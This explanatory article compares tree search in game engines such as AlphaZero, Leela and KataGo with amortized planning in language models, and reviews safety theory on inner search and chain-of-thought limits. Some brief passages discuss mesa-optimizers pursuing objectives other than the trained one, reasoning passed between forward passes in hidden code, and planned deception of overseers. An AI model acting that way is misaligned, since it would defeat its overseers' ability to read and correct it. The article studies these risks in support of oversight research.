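# Explicit tree search in game engines and amortized planning in language models

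## How game engines search, and where a neural network can plan without a search program

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by working out where it and its alternatives would lead. The classic method is tree search. Starting from the current position, a program generates the legal moves, then the replies to them, and compares the positions where these sequences end. Computer chess developed around this method. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, and the open-source program Stockfish both searched enormous numbers of positions and judged them with formulas that experts had written and tuned.

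Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, replaced those formulas with a neural network in their program AlphaZero. Given only the rules, AlphaZero started from random play and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours of training. Two open-source engines follow the same design, Leela Chess Zero for chess and KataGo for Go. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors, KataGo surpassed an earlier replication of AlphaZero that had used thousands of processors for two weeks.

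A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no search program. It still produces proofs and long pieces of software that seem to need planning, and any planning it does happens either in the network's calculations or in the reasoning text it writes. This difference matters to people who study AI safety because a search program leaves records that a person can inspect, and researchers have spent years learning how to interpret search-based game engines and make them fail. How much of that experience applies to language models depends on how similar the two kinds of planning are.

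### The parts of an engine

An AlphaZero-style engine consists of a simulator, a neural network and a search algorithm. The simulator is ordinary code that implements the rules. It lists the legal moves in a position, produces the position that follows each move, and detects when the game is over and scores the result as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

The network takes in a position and returns a policy, which is a probability for every move, and a value, which is a single number that estimates the final result. In these engines, the policy and value come from two output layers ("heads") on one shared body, though they are often described as separate policy and value networks. AlphaZero's chess policy covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. Leela's value head instead gives separate probabilities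 for a win, a draw and a loss, and the search uses the win probability minus the loss probability. KataGo has extra heads that predict, for example, which player will own each point of the board. These heads speed up training but aren't used to choose moves.

The method is general, but each trained network is specific to one game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well, even though the same algorithm trains networks for both games.

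The third part is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The name comes from older versions that evaluated a position by playing the game to the end many times with random moves. In AlphaZero, the value head evaluates the position instead.

### One search, step by step

The search keeps a tree in memory. Each node is a position and each branch is a move. For every move *a* in a position *s*, the program stores three numbers: the prior P(s,a), the probability that the policy head gave the move; the visit count N(s,a), the number of times the search has followed that branch; and the mean value Q(s,a) of all the evaluations below that branch. The search repeats a cycle that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides into four phases.

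1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the program follows at each node the move with the highest score under the rule below, until it arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion. It adds that position to the tree and stores the network's priors for the moves available there, each with zero visits.
3. Evaluation. The value head estimates the result from the new position. If the game is over, the simulator supplies the exact score instead.
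4. Backup. The program carries this number back up the path. It adds one to every visit count along the way and averages the number into every Q. What is good for one player is bad for the other, so the sign flips at each move.

The selection rule, which the literature calls PUCT, scores each move as

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where N(s) is the number of visits to the position itself. The Q term favors moves that have gone well so far. The other term favors moves that the network rated highly and the search has barely tried. It shrinks each time the search visits the move and grows slowly each time the search goes elsewhere, so a move with any prior at all gets another look eventually.

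The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms, though in practice it grows during a search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula in which *c* starts at 1.25 and rises with the logarithm of the visits. It is still only about 1.29 after 800 visits, the usual budget for a move in AlphaZero's training, but reaches about 5.2 after a million. A very long search therefore spreads its effort more widely than the short ones that produced the training data.

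When the budget runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits at the root of the tree.

### A worked example

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the policy head gives them priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. In this example, *c* is 1, unvisited moves have Q = 0, and N(s) starts at 1 because creating the root counts as a visit. The table shows each move's score just before each visit if every visit to B returns +0.5.

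| Visit | N(s) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | A | −0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.295 | 0.283 | 0.141 | A | −0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.104 | 0.346 | 0.173 | B | +0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.167 | 0.700 | 0.200 | B | +0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.222 | 0.649 | 0.224 | B | +0.5 |
| 14 | 14 | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.374 | A | |

The search visits A first because A has the higher prior, and the result is slightly bad. A still scores slightly higher than B, so the search tries it again and gets a worse result. A's mean value is now −0.3 and its score is −0.3 + 0.7 × √3 / 3 = 0.104. B has no visits yet and scores 0.2 × √3 = 0.346, so the search turns to B and finds a good position. B's mean value stays above A's from then on, and B gets eleven visits in a row. By visit 14, A's exploration term has grown enough for the search to check A once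 more. If the result is bad again, the search returns to B. The search now favors B, although the network initially ranked A first.

The engine picks the move with the most visits because a high average value can rest on very few evaluations. After visit 3, B has the best value, but that value comes from a single evaluation by a network that makes mistakes, and A still leads two visits to one. The moves are tied after visit 4, and B leads from visit 5 onward. An engine that stopped after three visits would have played A, because correcting a confident prior takes search time.

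Small choices in the code also affect when the search turns to B. Most published versions of the rule count only visits to the moves, without the extra one for the root. With that count, and with the prior breaking the tie at the start, the search would have turned to B one visit earlier. Engines also differ in the value they assume for an untried move. Schrittwieser and colleagues start it at zero, as this example does. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) describes an engine that scores it as a loss. Under that convention, if A went on averaging −0.3, the search would not try B until visit 19. According to Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo starts from the value of the parent position and subtracts a penalty that grows as the moves already tried account for more of the prior.

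AlphaZero also differs from older chess programs in how its search handles evaluation errors. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and uses the single evaluation at the end of that line. If the evaluation function is badly wrong about one position, that error can decide the move. MCTS instead averages the evaluations of all the positions it searches below a branch. Silver and colleagues suggest that the network's errors tend to cancel in a large enough subtree, and that this lets the search use a complicated evaluator that is sometimes badly wrong. As the search grows, visits concentrate on the best moves, so the average still approaches the value under best play. AlphaZero also examined far fewer positions in chess, about 80 thousand a second against 70 million for Stockfish.

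### How the network comes to copy its own search

AlphaZero's network learns from games that the engine plays against itself. At the start its weights are random, so its priors and values are noise. The engine runs a search of 800 cycles at every move, with some random noise added to the priors at the root so that it tries unusual moves, and picks its move in proportion to the visits. When the game ends, the program has two pieces of information about every position in it: how the search distributed its visits, and who won. It adjusts the network to reduce the error

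(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here *z* is the result of the game and *v* the value that the network predicted. π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave to move *a*, and p(a) is the probability that the policy head gave it. The first term pulls the value head toward the results of games. The second, a cross-entropy, is smallest when the policy matches the visit shares.

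In the worked example, the first thirteen visits split 2, 11 and 0. The policy had put 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the three moves, and its training target is roughly 0.15, 0.85 and 0. The cross-entropy term is 1.42 and would fall to 0.43 if the network matched the target exactly. After enough such updates, the network gives B a high prior in similar positions. The next search then begins roughly where this one finished, so it can use its visits to look further ahead and produce a better target. AlphaZero repeated this process over 44 million games of chess.

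The loop works only if visit shares are a better guide than the policy that guided the search. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) summarizes a theoretical result that supports this. As visits accumulate, rules such as PUCT approach the solution of a regularized optimization problem, so MCTS can count as a policy improvement operator. The result describes what the search converges to, given the values it has. It does not guarantee that any one search of 800 cycles improves on the prior, and wrong values can still lead a search to bad moves.

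So the engine's own network is already an amortized copy of its search. Amortized planning means choosing actions with a learned function that training has fitted to good solutions, instead of working out each new case from scratch. The term comes from accounting, where a large one-time cost is spread over all later uses. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Leela's training this way, as a model that keeps producing stronger, search-assisted versions of itself and then learns from their play. The team also skipped the self-play and trained new networks directly on stored games from an earlier Leela run, which had searched 600 nodes per move. In early experiments, the trained networks were virtually equal in strength whether the engine that produced the stored games had used an old convolutional network or a newer design. The team concluded that the quality of the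 search-assisted play matters far more than the underlying network.

A network can also learn from another engine's search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the winning chances of every legal move in every position from 10 million human games. The 15.3 billion estimates took the equivalent of about 8,864 days on one machine. They then trained a transformer, the type of network that language models use, to predict these estimates. During a game, the transformer runs no tree search. It uses what it learned from Stockfish's earlier searches to approximate Stockfish's estimates, even in the many positions that no training game contained. It plays well but does not match Stockfish.

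Some networks described as using "no search" still rely on a shallow one. A network that outputs a policy can choose a move in one run. A network that outputs values has to run once for each legal move, which Monroe and colleagues put at twenty runs for a typical position, and ordinary code then picks the best move. If the network values positions rather than moves, that code must also use the rules to generate the position after each move, which makes the process a tree search one move deep.

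### What a person can read off an engine

A reader can inspect much of an AlphaZero-style engine without special tools. The simulator's code contains the rules and the definition of a win, so anyone can look up what the engine maximizes. Any additions to that objective are also visible in the code or settings. For example, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2026) describes an optional term in Leela's search that favors shorter wins.

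After a search, the tree holds the prior, visit count and mean value of every move the engine examined. The visit counts show how the engine divided its search among the moves. Following the most visited move from node to node gives the engine's predicted line of play for both sides, and comparing the priors with the visit counts shows where the search departed from the network's policy. In the worked example, a person could see that A had the higher prior, that two evaluations were unfavorable to it, and that the engine chose B because of the strong positions it led to.

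The tree doesn't record why the network produced its numbers. It shows that the position after A received −0.2, but not whether that came from an exposed king, a weak pawn or a meaningless quirk of training. The Leela network that Sandmann and colleagues examine has about 95 million parameters in 15 layers, and after each layer it represents the board as 64 lists of 768 numbers. A program can print all of these numbers, but none of them is labeled, so a person can follow the search without being able to interpret the network outputs it depends on.

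Even an explicit search can be partly unreadable. Schrittwieser and colleagues built MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches without a simulator. In place of the rules, a learned network takes a list of numbers representing the current position, along with a candidate move, and predicts the list representing the next position. Training does not require these lists to describe a real board. The program checks which moves are legal only at the root, and deeper in the tree the search can continue past the end of the game. MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in chess, shogi and Go. Its tree still has visits and values, and each branch still has a move attached, but its nodes are not board positions that anyone can look at.

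### What a language model does instead

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one run of the network, called a forward pass, the text so far passes through a fixed number of layers, and the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The lists of numbers that the layers produce are the network's activations. A program picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

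This broadly resembles an engine's policy head, with tokens in place of moves. The network type can even be the same, since Leela's current networks are transformers, and Ruoss and colleagues used the kind of transformer found in language models, with a chess position written out in 77 characters. But an ordinary language model has no simulator that produces the consequences of a sentence, no tree, no visit counts, and usually no value head whose estimates feed back into the choice. An engine can add visits when a position is hard, whereas a language model's forward pass has the same number of layers however hard the question is.

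Written reasoning, or chain of thought, partly makes up for this. The model writes text before its answer, and each token becomes input for later forward passes, so they can build on earlier ones. A model can write down a candidate step, examine it, drop it and try another. Developers now train models specifically to do this, and Sandmann and colleagues argue that the training has much in common with Leela's. The model samples several complete chains of reasoning for each problem, and a checker evaluates the final answers. Training then makes the tokens in successful chains more likely and those in failed chains less likely. The results of exploration thus train the network that guided it, as visit counts do in Leela.

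Sandmann and colleagues also describe a limit to this resemblance. In MCTS, values travel back up the tree and redirect later visits, so a search can escape a bad prior, but sampled chains have no such mechanism. In the worked example, two poor results were enough to move the search from A to B. A sampler with the same priors would keep drawing A seven times in ten until a training update changed the network. If none of the sampled chains reaches a correct answer, they all earn the same reward and the update has nothing to reinforce. They offer this as one possible explanation for why reinforcement learning took so long to work on language models, since a model had to be good enough to succeed occasionally before it could start to improve.

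### Three places where planning can sit

Planning can happen in an outer program that calls the network, in the network's activations, or in text that the model writes and then builds on.

AlphaZero, Leela and KataGo all have an outer search program, and developers can build one around a language model too. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) covers models trained to play board games with both kinds of planning. In external planning, a search procedure outside the model explores the moves. In internal planning, the model works through possible continuations in its own output, so "internal" refers to text that a person can read, not to the model's activations.

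Reasoning models plan visibly, in text. In that text a model can list alternatives and reject them, as in a search tree. But while an engine's code selects the move with the highest visit count, no code ties a language model's answer to the reasons in its chain of thought. Researchers therefore have to measure the text's faithfulness, which is the extent to which it reports what produced the answer.

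Planning in the activations, called latent planning when a language model does it, produces no written steps for a reader to follow. It is easy to confuse with amortized planning. The term "amortized planner" describes how a network acquired its skill, by being fitted to good solutions in training, but not how it produces a move. The network might have learned a large stock of patterns, such as the kinds of position in which a sacrifice near the king tends to work. Or its layers might represent the sacrifice, the forced reply and the follow-up, and use the follow-up to pick the sacrifice. That would be look-ahead within a single forward pass. Both kinds of network could play the same move, so watching them play will often not tell them apart. The same difficulty applies to the theoretical distinction between direct and amortized optimization.

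A system can plan in more than one of the three places. Leela runs a search program that uses a network which may itself look ahead, and a reasoning model can determine part of its answer in its activations before it writes any text.

### Looking inside a network, and measuring strength

Researchers use the same few methods to study the activations of chess networks, puzzle-solving agents and language models.

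A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations, such as the square a piece will move to two turns from now. If the probe succeeds on positions it has not seen, the activations contain that information, though the network may not be using it. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights provides a baseline for how much the probe can work out by itself.

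Activation patching tests whether a network uses particular activations to compute its output. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ slightly, such as a chess position and the same position with one piece removed. They then copy some activations from one run into the other, perhaps those for a single square at a single layer, and measure how much the output changes.

Ablation means disabling a component of a network, often by setting its output to zero, and checking what the network can no longer do. The component can be as large as a layer or as small as one entry in an attention table, where each entry controls how much one square or token uses information from another.

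Steering shifts a network's behavior in a particular way by adding a chosen direction to its activations during a forward pass. Sandmann and colleagues use steering at varying strengths, for example to make a chess network put less weight on safety.

Comparisons of playing strength use the Elo scale, on which the difference between two ratings predicts the score. In the version Schrittwieser and colleagues use, player *a* beats player *b* with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((e(b) − e(a))/400)), where e is the rating. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The gain of more than 100 points that Monroe and colleagues report for Leela with a new network is therefore large for an engine that was already near the top. Ratings can be compared only within one pool of players. For example, the largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained earned a blitz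 rating of 2895 against humans on the chess site Lichess but 2299 against bots there.

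## What theory predicts about search and amortized planning

Theoretical work on these systems covers how search programs and trained networks behave when they get more computing power or unfamiliar inputs, and whether training can create a search process inside a network that has no search program. The safety arguments are informal and come mostly from online essays and the discussions under them. The theorems come from machine learning and complexity theory and hold only under specific assumptions.

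### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, separates two ways of producing a good answer. A direct optimizer works out the best answer to each input when the input arrives. An amortized optimizer learns one function from many solved cases and applies it to every new input. A comment under the essay gives the simplest formulas. For a direct optimizer *g*,

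g(x) = argmin over y in A of L(y),

where x is the input, A is the set of answers the system has time to consider, and L(y) measures how bad the answer y is for that input. For an amortized optimizer,

g(x) = f(x; φ*), where φ* = argmin over φ of the average of L(y, f(x; φ)) over the pairs (x, y) in D.

Here D is a dataset of inputs paired with good answers, f is a network with adjustable parameters φ, and L measures how far the network's output is from the stored answer. Both formulas contain a minimization. A direct optimizer repeats it for every input, while an amortized optimizer does it only once, in training. Millidge's own formulas express the same idea for Bayesian inference, where the answer is the parameters of a probability distribution.

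Tree search is Millidge's standard example of direct optimization. The chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained closely fits the formula for amortized optimization, with Stockfish's estimates as the dataset. AlphaZero combines the two methods. Millidge thinks advanced AI will probably be a hybrid too, with most of the work amortized. He also thinks people are hybrids who act on habit in familiar situations and plan in new ones.

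Millidge expects the two kinds of optimizer to fail differently. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best answer according to its objective. More computation can therefore take a planner arbitrarily far from its past behavior, and its safety depends on the objective. An amortized optimizer with unlimited computing power reproduces the distribution of answers in its data as well as possible. It should stay near past behavior, and if the data contain almost nothing unsafe, the main danger is misgeneralization, where the network responds badly to inputs unlike its training cases.

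Millidge gives the example of a language model trained on internet text up to 2022. If a user asks for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment, a better-trained model will only be better at producing what people in 2022 would have written under that title. Millidge concludes that amortized systems are less likely to gain abilities suddenly, and that developers can shape them through the choice of data as well as the reward.

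Commenters dispute several steps of this argument. One points out that developers can use computing power to produce the data. If a planner generates the training examples, anything the planner would do can end up in them, and filtering out the bad solutions may be as hard as constraining the planner. AlphaZero is trained this way, with its network learning from search results that improve as the network does. Reasoning models that learn from their own successful attempts also lack a fixed body of past behavior to stay near.

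Another commenter objects that any behavior, including harmful planning, can count as modeling a distribution, so this description doesn't by itself show that a system is safe. Millidge uses scaling laws, the regular curves that relate a network's error to its size and training data, to argue that developers can predict how an amortized system will behave on unfamiliar inputs. A commenter replies that researchers measure those curves on inputs similar to the training data, and that nobody can list all the unfamiliar inputs on which to check them. This objection is serious because the case for the safety of amortized systems depends on how they behave on unfamiliar inputs.

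### How far a search moves away from its network

For AlphaZero, there is a more exact account of how search departs from learned behavior. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, proved that the visit counts at a position approximate the solution of an optimization problem. Let π be the prior from the policy head, q the list of mean values that the search has found for the moves, and y any way of dividing probability among the moves. The problem is to find the y that maximizes

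q·y − λ KL(π, y).

The term q·y is the average value of a move drawn from y. KL(π, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a) log(π(a)/y(a)), which grows as y moves away from the network's policy π. The solution therefore favors moves with high values but incurs a penalty for departing from π. The weight λ sets the size of that penalty. For k legal moves and N visits, λ is c√N/(k + N), which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N as N grows. The exact solution gives each move the probability λπ(a)/(α − q(a)), where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

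After thirteen visits in the previous section's worked example, moves A, B and C had 2, 11 and 0 visits and mean values of −0.3, +0.5 and 0. If visits are counted as in that example, λ is √14/16, or about 0.234, and the exact solution is 0.190, 0.768 and 0.042. Grill and colleagues add one visit to every move to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the visit shares 0.188, 0.750 and 0.063. These shares are close to the exact solution, although the search started from a prior of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

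The proof shows that PUCT always picks the move whose visit count, if increased slightly, would raise the objective fastest. The chosen move's share of visits is never larger than its share in the exact solution, so each visit tends to bring the two closer. Both results assume that every move has a prior above zero and take the values q as given, whether or not they are correct. If the solution stayed fixed during a search, no move's visit share could differ from it by more than (k − 1)/(k + N), or about 2.3 percentage points for k = 20 legal moves and N = 800 visits. In a real search the values change and λ shrinks, so this bound doesn't strictly apply.

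This supports part of Millidge's prediction. With the slowly growing *c* that Schrittwieser and colleagues use, and 20 legal moves, λ falls from about 0.045 after 800 visits to about 0.005 after a million. The network's policy therefore constrains the longer search far less, and the search's own value estimates dominate. A long search can then depart from the policy either because it has found a better move or because its value estimates are wrong.

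The theorem also shows a similarity between search and training. Several reinforcement learning methods update a network to raise expected reward while penalizing distance from an earlier policy, and developers often train language models with such a penalty. AlphaZero's search solves a similar problem for a single position without changing the network's weights, and training then updates the weights so that the network reproduces the result.

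Grill and colleagues used their result to improve MuZero by replacing the visit counts with the exact solution. After a search finds a strong move, it needs many more visits before the counts reflect it, whereas the exact solution changes at once. The new version did better when the search budget was small. On a simulated running task the average score rose from 533 to 644, though on another it stayed about the same (887 against 882).

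### Whether training can build a search process inside a network

Millidge warns that training on solved cases could produce a network that is internally a direct optimizer, which could undo the safety argument for amortized systems. This could happen because, for some problems, the best way to reproduce the right answers may be to solve the problem each time. Millidge thinks current networks make this difficult, because a forward pass has a fixed length, no loops and little support for branching. A direct optimizer could also form across several forward passes if each pass left information in the text for the next, possibly in a hidden code. A commenter thinks Millidge is too confident that current networks make this difficult, because nobody knows what kind of network a direct optimizer requires.

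The caveat refers to an earlier argument by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an explicit internal objective. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though its designer optimized it to keep water in a bottle. A trained network that is itself an optimizer is called a mesa-optimizer.

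One worry is that a search that arises in training may have a different objective from the one developers trained the model on. Suppose developers train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent may learn to seek red objects, and it will score perfectly until it encounters a blue door. The objective of such a search would be somewhere in the weights, unlike AlphaZero's, which is in its code.

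Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when training would favor such a search. Optimization can happen in training, which tunes the network in advance, or at run time, when the network works on a particular case. They measure it in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose the environment contains N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training has P bits to spend, and it costs f(x) bits to build a network that can do x bits of optimization at run time. The rest of the training budget has to cover all N situations, so each situation gets a total of

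(P − f(x))/N + x.

If the budget allows, the best x is where f′(x) = N. More run-time search is therefore worth building as long as another bit of it takes fewer than N bits of training. This is rarely the case with ten situations but nearly always is with a billion. The model assumes that the situations have nothing in common and that the training needed to build a search doesn't depend on N. Real tasks share a lot of structure, so tuned heuristics do better than the model predicts.

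They also argue that training tends to favor simple solutions, and that a procedure for solving mazes takes less space to describe than the list of turns through one long maze. For both reasons, they expected chess to reward search. They wrote that if a plain network could be trained to play chess well, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer does play well without a search program, though it may still search internally.

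The same work contains reasons to doubt that a network would learn to search. Limits on computing time should favor heuristics worked out in advance, and when a search program is already built around the network, a second search inside the network should help less. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of its parts are in place.

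Ivan Vendrov developed the point about computing time into a counterargument in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (August 2022). Human programmers like search because it makes programs short, and they can usually let a program run longer. Vendrov describes training, by contrast, as looking for the best approximate solution that fits within fixed limits, such as 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any capacity the network uses to compare candidates is unavailable for better heuristics. Vendrov made an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, where heuristics save little computation and search might work better.

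John Wentworth (2022) replied two days later in *What's General-Purpose Search* that this picture of search is too crude. People planning a trip to the grocery store notice that free time is scarce and stores are plentiful, so they choose a time first and then whichever store is on the way, rather than generating complete plans and rejecting the bad ones. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for it.

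Such a process can be efficient because there are general ways to produce heuristics, such as ignoring some of a problem's constraints. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the solution is a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line helps you choose which corridor to try. Heuristics like this depend much more on the environment than on the goal, so a system can reuse them for many goals. Search is also recursive. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle may go through Sacramento, and finding the way to Sacramento is another search problem. A network that can apply one search procedure to any goal needs only one copy of it for all these subproblems, and Wentworth expects training to favor this reuse.

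In a comment under the essay, Vendrov conceded that the existence of general methods for producing heuristics was a strong argument, and that it made him substantially more inclined to expect efficient search algorithms inside networks. But he thought the argument from recursion applied only to networks that can run the same layers repeatedly, which ordinary transformers can't do within a forward pass.

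He also continued to reject the claim that training favors short descriptions, arguing that it favors small weights, which he considered a different property. He added that if most of a large model's parameters were unnecessary, researchers should be able to compress a model like GPT-3 by a factor of ten to a hundred, but they had managed only about a factor of two before performance collapsed. Lucius Bushnaq answered that small weights and short descriptions may turn out to be nearly equivalent, and that a factor of two already leaves half the parameters free. The exchange left that question open. A later hypothesis supports the other side on architecture. In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues propose that transformers have a built-in bias toward learning optimization procedures that run within a forward pass.

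### What counts as search

Part of this dispute is about what "search" means. Vendrov uses the word for a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best, and the more candidates it considers, the more it counts as search. By that standard, a human expert who weighs a few dozen options searches only a little. By Wentworth's definition, the same expert is a clear example of search, because the expert can take on almost any goal. Vendrov objected that Wentworth's definition would also include the standard method for solving linear equations, which computes the answer without comparing any candidates. Wentworth replied that search and a narrow sense of optimization are nearly the same thing, since both take an objective and return something that scores well on it.

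Abram Demski had drawn a related distinction in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can try any option, evaluate it and try again, and only its final output matters. A controller acts in the world and can take only one path through it, so every step matters. A heat-seeking missile is a controller that may rely on fixed formulas. A chess engine is also a controller, because it can't take moves back, but it contains a selection process that compares lines of play before each move.

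Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection. Demski warns that this leaves out systems that steer effectively toward an outcome without comparing options. Such a system could still be badly misaligned, though it would be less likely to work out a plan to deceive its overseers. Showing that a language model contains no tree search would therefore reduce the risk of planned deception but wouldn't rule out bad misalignment.

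Networks may also fall somewhere in between. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares them to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster can't search much in that time and relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower search. The comparison suits AlphaZero's policy head particularly well, since it is trained to match the result of a search. *Searching for Search* is more skeptical of the whole debate, and argues that researchers know little about which algorithms networks learn and are unclear about what "search" covers.

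### What a forward pass and written steps can compute

Complexity theory puts firmer limits on what can happen in one forward pass. Nearly all known results place transformers without written reasoning inside TC⁰, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when the number of layers is fixed regardless of input length and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of that length. These circuits may use gates that check whether most of their inputs are 1.

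William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved one of these results for networks with a fixed number of layers and limited precision, meaning that the number of digits the network can store in each activation grows only with the logarithm of the input length. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes their finding that a logic with "for most" statements can express everything such a network computes. That logic can't express anything outside TC⁰.

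Problems that consist of many dependent steps probably lie outside this class. One example is working out the final order of five different cups from a written list of swaps. A given transformer may solve this for lists up to some length, but no fixed-depth transformer of this kind can solve it for every length if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class whose circuits may get deeper as the input grows. Complexity theorists generally believe that TC⁰ is smaller, but this has not been proved.

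Written reasoning lifts the limit because it adds forward passes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the gain depends on the number of written steps. If that number can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of steps, they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

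The proofs work by construction. Each written token records one step of the simulated machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote to its memory tape and the direction it moved. On the next forward pass, the transformer adds up the past movements to find the machine's position, looks up what it last wrote there and produces the next step. Li and colleagues obtained a similar result under the stricter assumption of constant precision. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied arithmetic and systems of linear equations. Under the same conjecture about TC⁰, a transformer of fixed depth can't answer these problems directly unless its size grows faster than any power of the input length, but a transformer of constant size can solve them by writing out the steps.

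These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, whereas a chessboard always has 64 squares, so they don't rule out a network that plays perfect chess in one pass. They also don't rule out a shallow search that fits into the available layers. The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

Search still does much more sequential work than a single forward pass. If Leela evaluates one position at a time, a search of 800 visits runs a 15-layer network 800 times, for a total of 12,000 layers in sequence, compared with 15 in a single forward pass.

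### Implications for safety lessons, and possible tests

If Millidge's picture is right, a language model without written reasoning resembles an engine's policy head much more than the whole engine. Lessons about the errors of policy networks should then carry over to it. Lessons about planners that optimize their objective more strongly with more computation should apply mainly when developers add search or long reasoning. A commenter suggests a way to test this. In rejection sampling, a language model writes many answers and a learned reward model picks the best, which is direct optimization at run time. Reinforcement learning can instead train the language model on the same reward model's scores, which amortizes the work. Both methods optimize the same imperfect objective, so researchers can compare how each one's errors change as they apply more optimization. According to the commenter,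 experiments have already found that true quality follows differently shaped curves under the two methods, at least on inputs like those in training.

Hubinger et al. and Wentworth give reasons to expect that lessons about an engine's search could apply inside a network, though researchers would not have the visit counts and readable objective that an engine provides. They can look for internal search with probes and activation patching, and experiments on Leela's network and on a puzzle-solving agent have found look-ahead in the activations. To establish Wentworth's version, in which one procedure serves many goals, a researcher would also have to replace the goal inside the network and see it produce competent plans for the new one. Hubinger et al.'s remark about built-in search suggests training the same network with and without an outer search program and comparing how much look-ahead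 develops inside.

If Vendrov's original argument is right, networks should often search internally when solving random mazes and rarely do so where heuristics work well. Finding that a network compares many candidates internally while playing an ordinary, pattern-rich game would be evidence against the argument. If it holds, a detector built to find tree search in language models would mostly find nothing. By Demski's reasoning, that would not show the models to be safe, so overseers would still need to test what a model's behavior leads to.

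The results on written steps matter most directly for oversight. If a task requires more dependent steps than a forward pass can perform, a model has to use its text to solve it, and an overseer can read that text. Researchers can test this by forbidding written reasoning and checking whether accuracy falls as the number of required steps grows. The protection is limited because deeper networks can do more before they write anything, and because the theorems require the tokens to carry the intermediate results but not to be understandable to a person.

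## Controlled comparisons of play with and without search

A game engine's neural network can choose moves without search, so a researcher can enter the network and the full engine in the same tournament and measure what search adds. Language models allow similar experiments. Developers can build a search program around a language model, train the model to write out a search as text, or let it reason in writing before it moves, then compare each version with the same model answering directly.

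### Engines with the search program switched off

Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers to predict Stockfish's estimates of winning chances, called action values, and much of the later work on chess networks builds on this experiment. Stockfish had 50 milliseconds for each of the 15.3 billion estimates. The largest transformer has 270 million parameters in 16 layers. It takes in a position and one move, and returns a probability for each of 128 equal ranges of winning chance. Ordinary code then uses these probabilities to calculate the average winning chance for each move, and plays the move with the highest average.

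This transformer played a tournament against Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela, with 400 games for each pair of players. AlphaZero and Leela each played in three versions, one with only the policy network, one with only the value network, and one with 400 search cycles, or simulations, per move.

| Player | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
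| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | | 2299 | |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | | | 2711 |

The AlphaZero and Leela rows are controlled comparisons, because the network stays the same and only the search changes. AlphaZero with search is 478 Elo points stronger than its value network alone. By the Elo formula, it should score about 94 points in 100 games against that network, counting a draw as half a point. Leela gains 440 Elo points from search. These figures understate the benefit of looking ahead, because the value-network player already searches one move deep. The policy networks, which run once per move, are weaker than the full engines by 693 Elo points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela.

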